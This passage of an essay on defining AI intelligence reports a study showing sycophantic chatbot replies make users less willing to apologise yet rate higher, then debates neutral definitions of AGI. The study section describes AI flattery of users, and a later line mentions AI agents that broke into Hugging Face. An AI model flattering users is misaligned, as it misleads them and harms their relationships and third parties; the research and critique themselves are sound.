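| Imagined quarrel, warm or neutral tone | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined quarrel, reply labelled human or AI | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Live chat about a real quarrel | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

Neither a friendly tone nor telling people that the reply came from an AI significantly changed these effects. When participants wrote a message to the other person, 75% of those who had received disapproving replies apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received approving ones. Yet participants rated the approving replies about 9% to 15% higher in quality, trusted their source more and were 13% more inclined to return to it.

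The experiments compared approval with disapproval and had no neutral condition, because participants tended to read neutral replies as approval. So the gap may come partly from criticism making people humbler, and not only from flattery making them more stubborn. In the live chats, some participants had presumably been in the right, so a chatbot that took their side was giving them good advice. The imagined quarrels avoid this problem because other people had already judged who was at fault, but participants had nothing at stake in them. All three experiments measured what people said they would do after one exchange, and Cheng and colleagues warn that the results may not apply outside the United States.

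The preprint *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) concluded that anyone could be susceptible to sycophantic AI, while the version published in *Science* narrowed this to almost anyone. The study tested models older than the leading ones of late 2026, which may flatter people more or less often.

Even with these limits, the results are strong evidence that users' ratings are a poor measure of how well advice serves them. They also add to the benefits and harms that a measure of usefulness would need to count. A man who asks a chatbot about a quarrel with his sister enjoys being told that he was right, and the developer gains a loyal customer. But he may lose a relationship he wanted to keep, and his sister, who never used the product, would lose it too. A developer that collects only his ratings will see his enjoyment and its own gain, but not the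 harm to him or his sister.

None of this shows that a flattering model is less intelligent. Guessing what somebody wants to hear takes some understanding of people, and the same model might give excellent criticism if its training had rewarded that.

### The case for staying neutral about ends

People who worry about AI have a strong reason to keep benefit out of the definition of intelligence. If a system had to be beneficial to count as intelligent, the agents that broke into Hugging Face would not count because of the harm they did, and we would need another word for the ability that made them so effective. A government also needs a test that a malicious system can pass if it wants to know whether a model can help someone attack a power station.

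OpenAI's Charter partly separates the definition of AGI from its benefit. As Blili-Hamelin and colleagues quote it, OpenAI's mission is to ensure that AGI "benefits all of humanity", and a separate clause defines AGI. If benefit were part of the definition, OpenAI could fulfil that mission without doing anything, because a harmful system wouldn't count as AGI.

But the Charter's definition isn't neutral in the way that Legg and Hutter's is. By counting only "economically valuable" work, it favours the goals of people who can pay and leaves out unpaid work such as caring for an elderly father. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, following *Levels of AGI*, say that this assumes other work is less valuable, but it doesn't if the definition is read strictly as a description. A statistician who counts the cars on a road isn't claiming that pedestrians matter less. The assumption comes in when somebody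 uses the count to decide where to spend money, for example on widening the road.

Most of the definitions therefore still work as descriptions despite the critics' objection. Someone can accept everything Cave says about history and everything Blili-Hamelin and colleagues say about hidden choices, and still measure how quickly a system learns or how wide a range of goals it can achieve. The objection does defeat definitions that use words such as "useful" or "utility" without naming a beneficiary, as Goldfeder and colleagues' definition does. Those definitions are incomplete even as descriptions, because two people could apply them to the same system and get opposite answers.

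The objection succeeds as an argument against using these definitions as targets. A company trying to build the most intelligent system it can has not yet decided whether the system should serve the shop or its customers, and whoever pays for it will probably decide. Critics can add that descriptions of AI usually come to guide the work they describe. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues compare them to university rankings, since people reorganise their work around a measure once it exists. AI researchers have treated human-level intelligence as a goal since the field began, so an objection to using the definitions as targets applies to most of their uses.

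Blili-Hamelin and colleagues want the people whom AI affects to help choose the target. They cite forestry groups in India and Nepal that allowed one member per household, usually a man, and met when women were busy with housework. Women used the forests most, and leaving them out made the groups less effective as well as less fair. They argue that publishing the reasons for a decision isn't enough if most people lack the expertise to challenge it, so they suggest methods such as citizens' assemblies, in which ordinary people study and debate an issue. An assembly would be a reasonable way to decide whether shops should be allowed to use the warranty system, but a poor way to find out how many warranties the system can sell.
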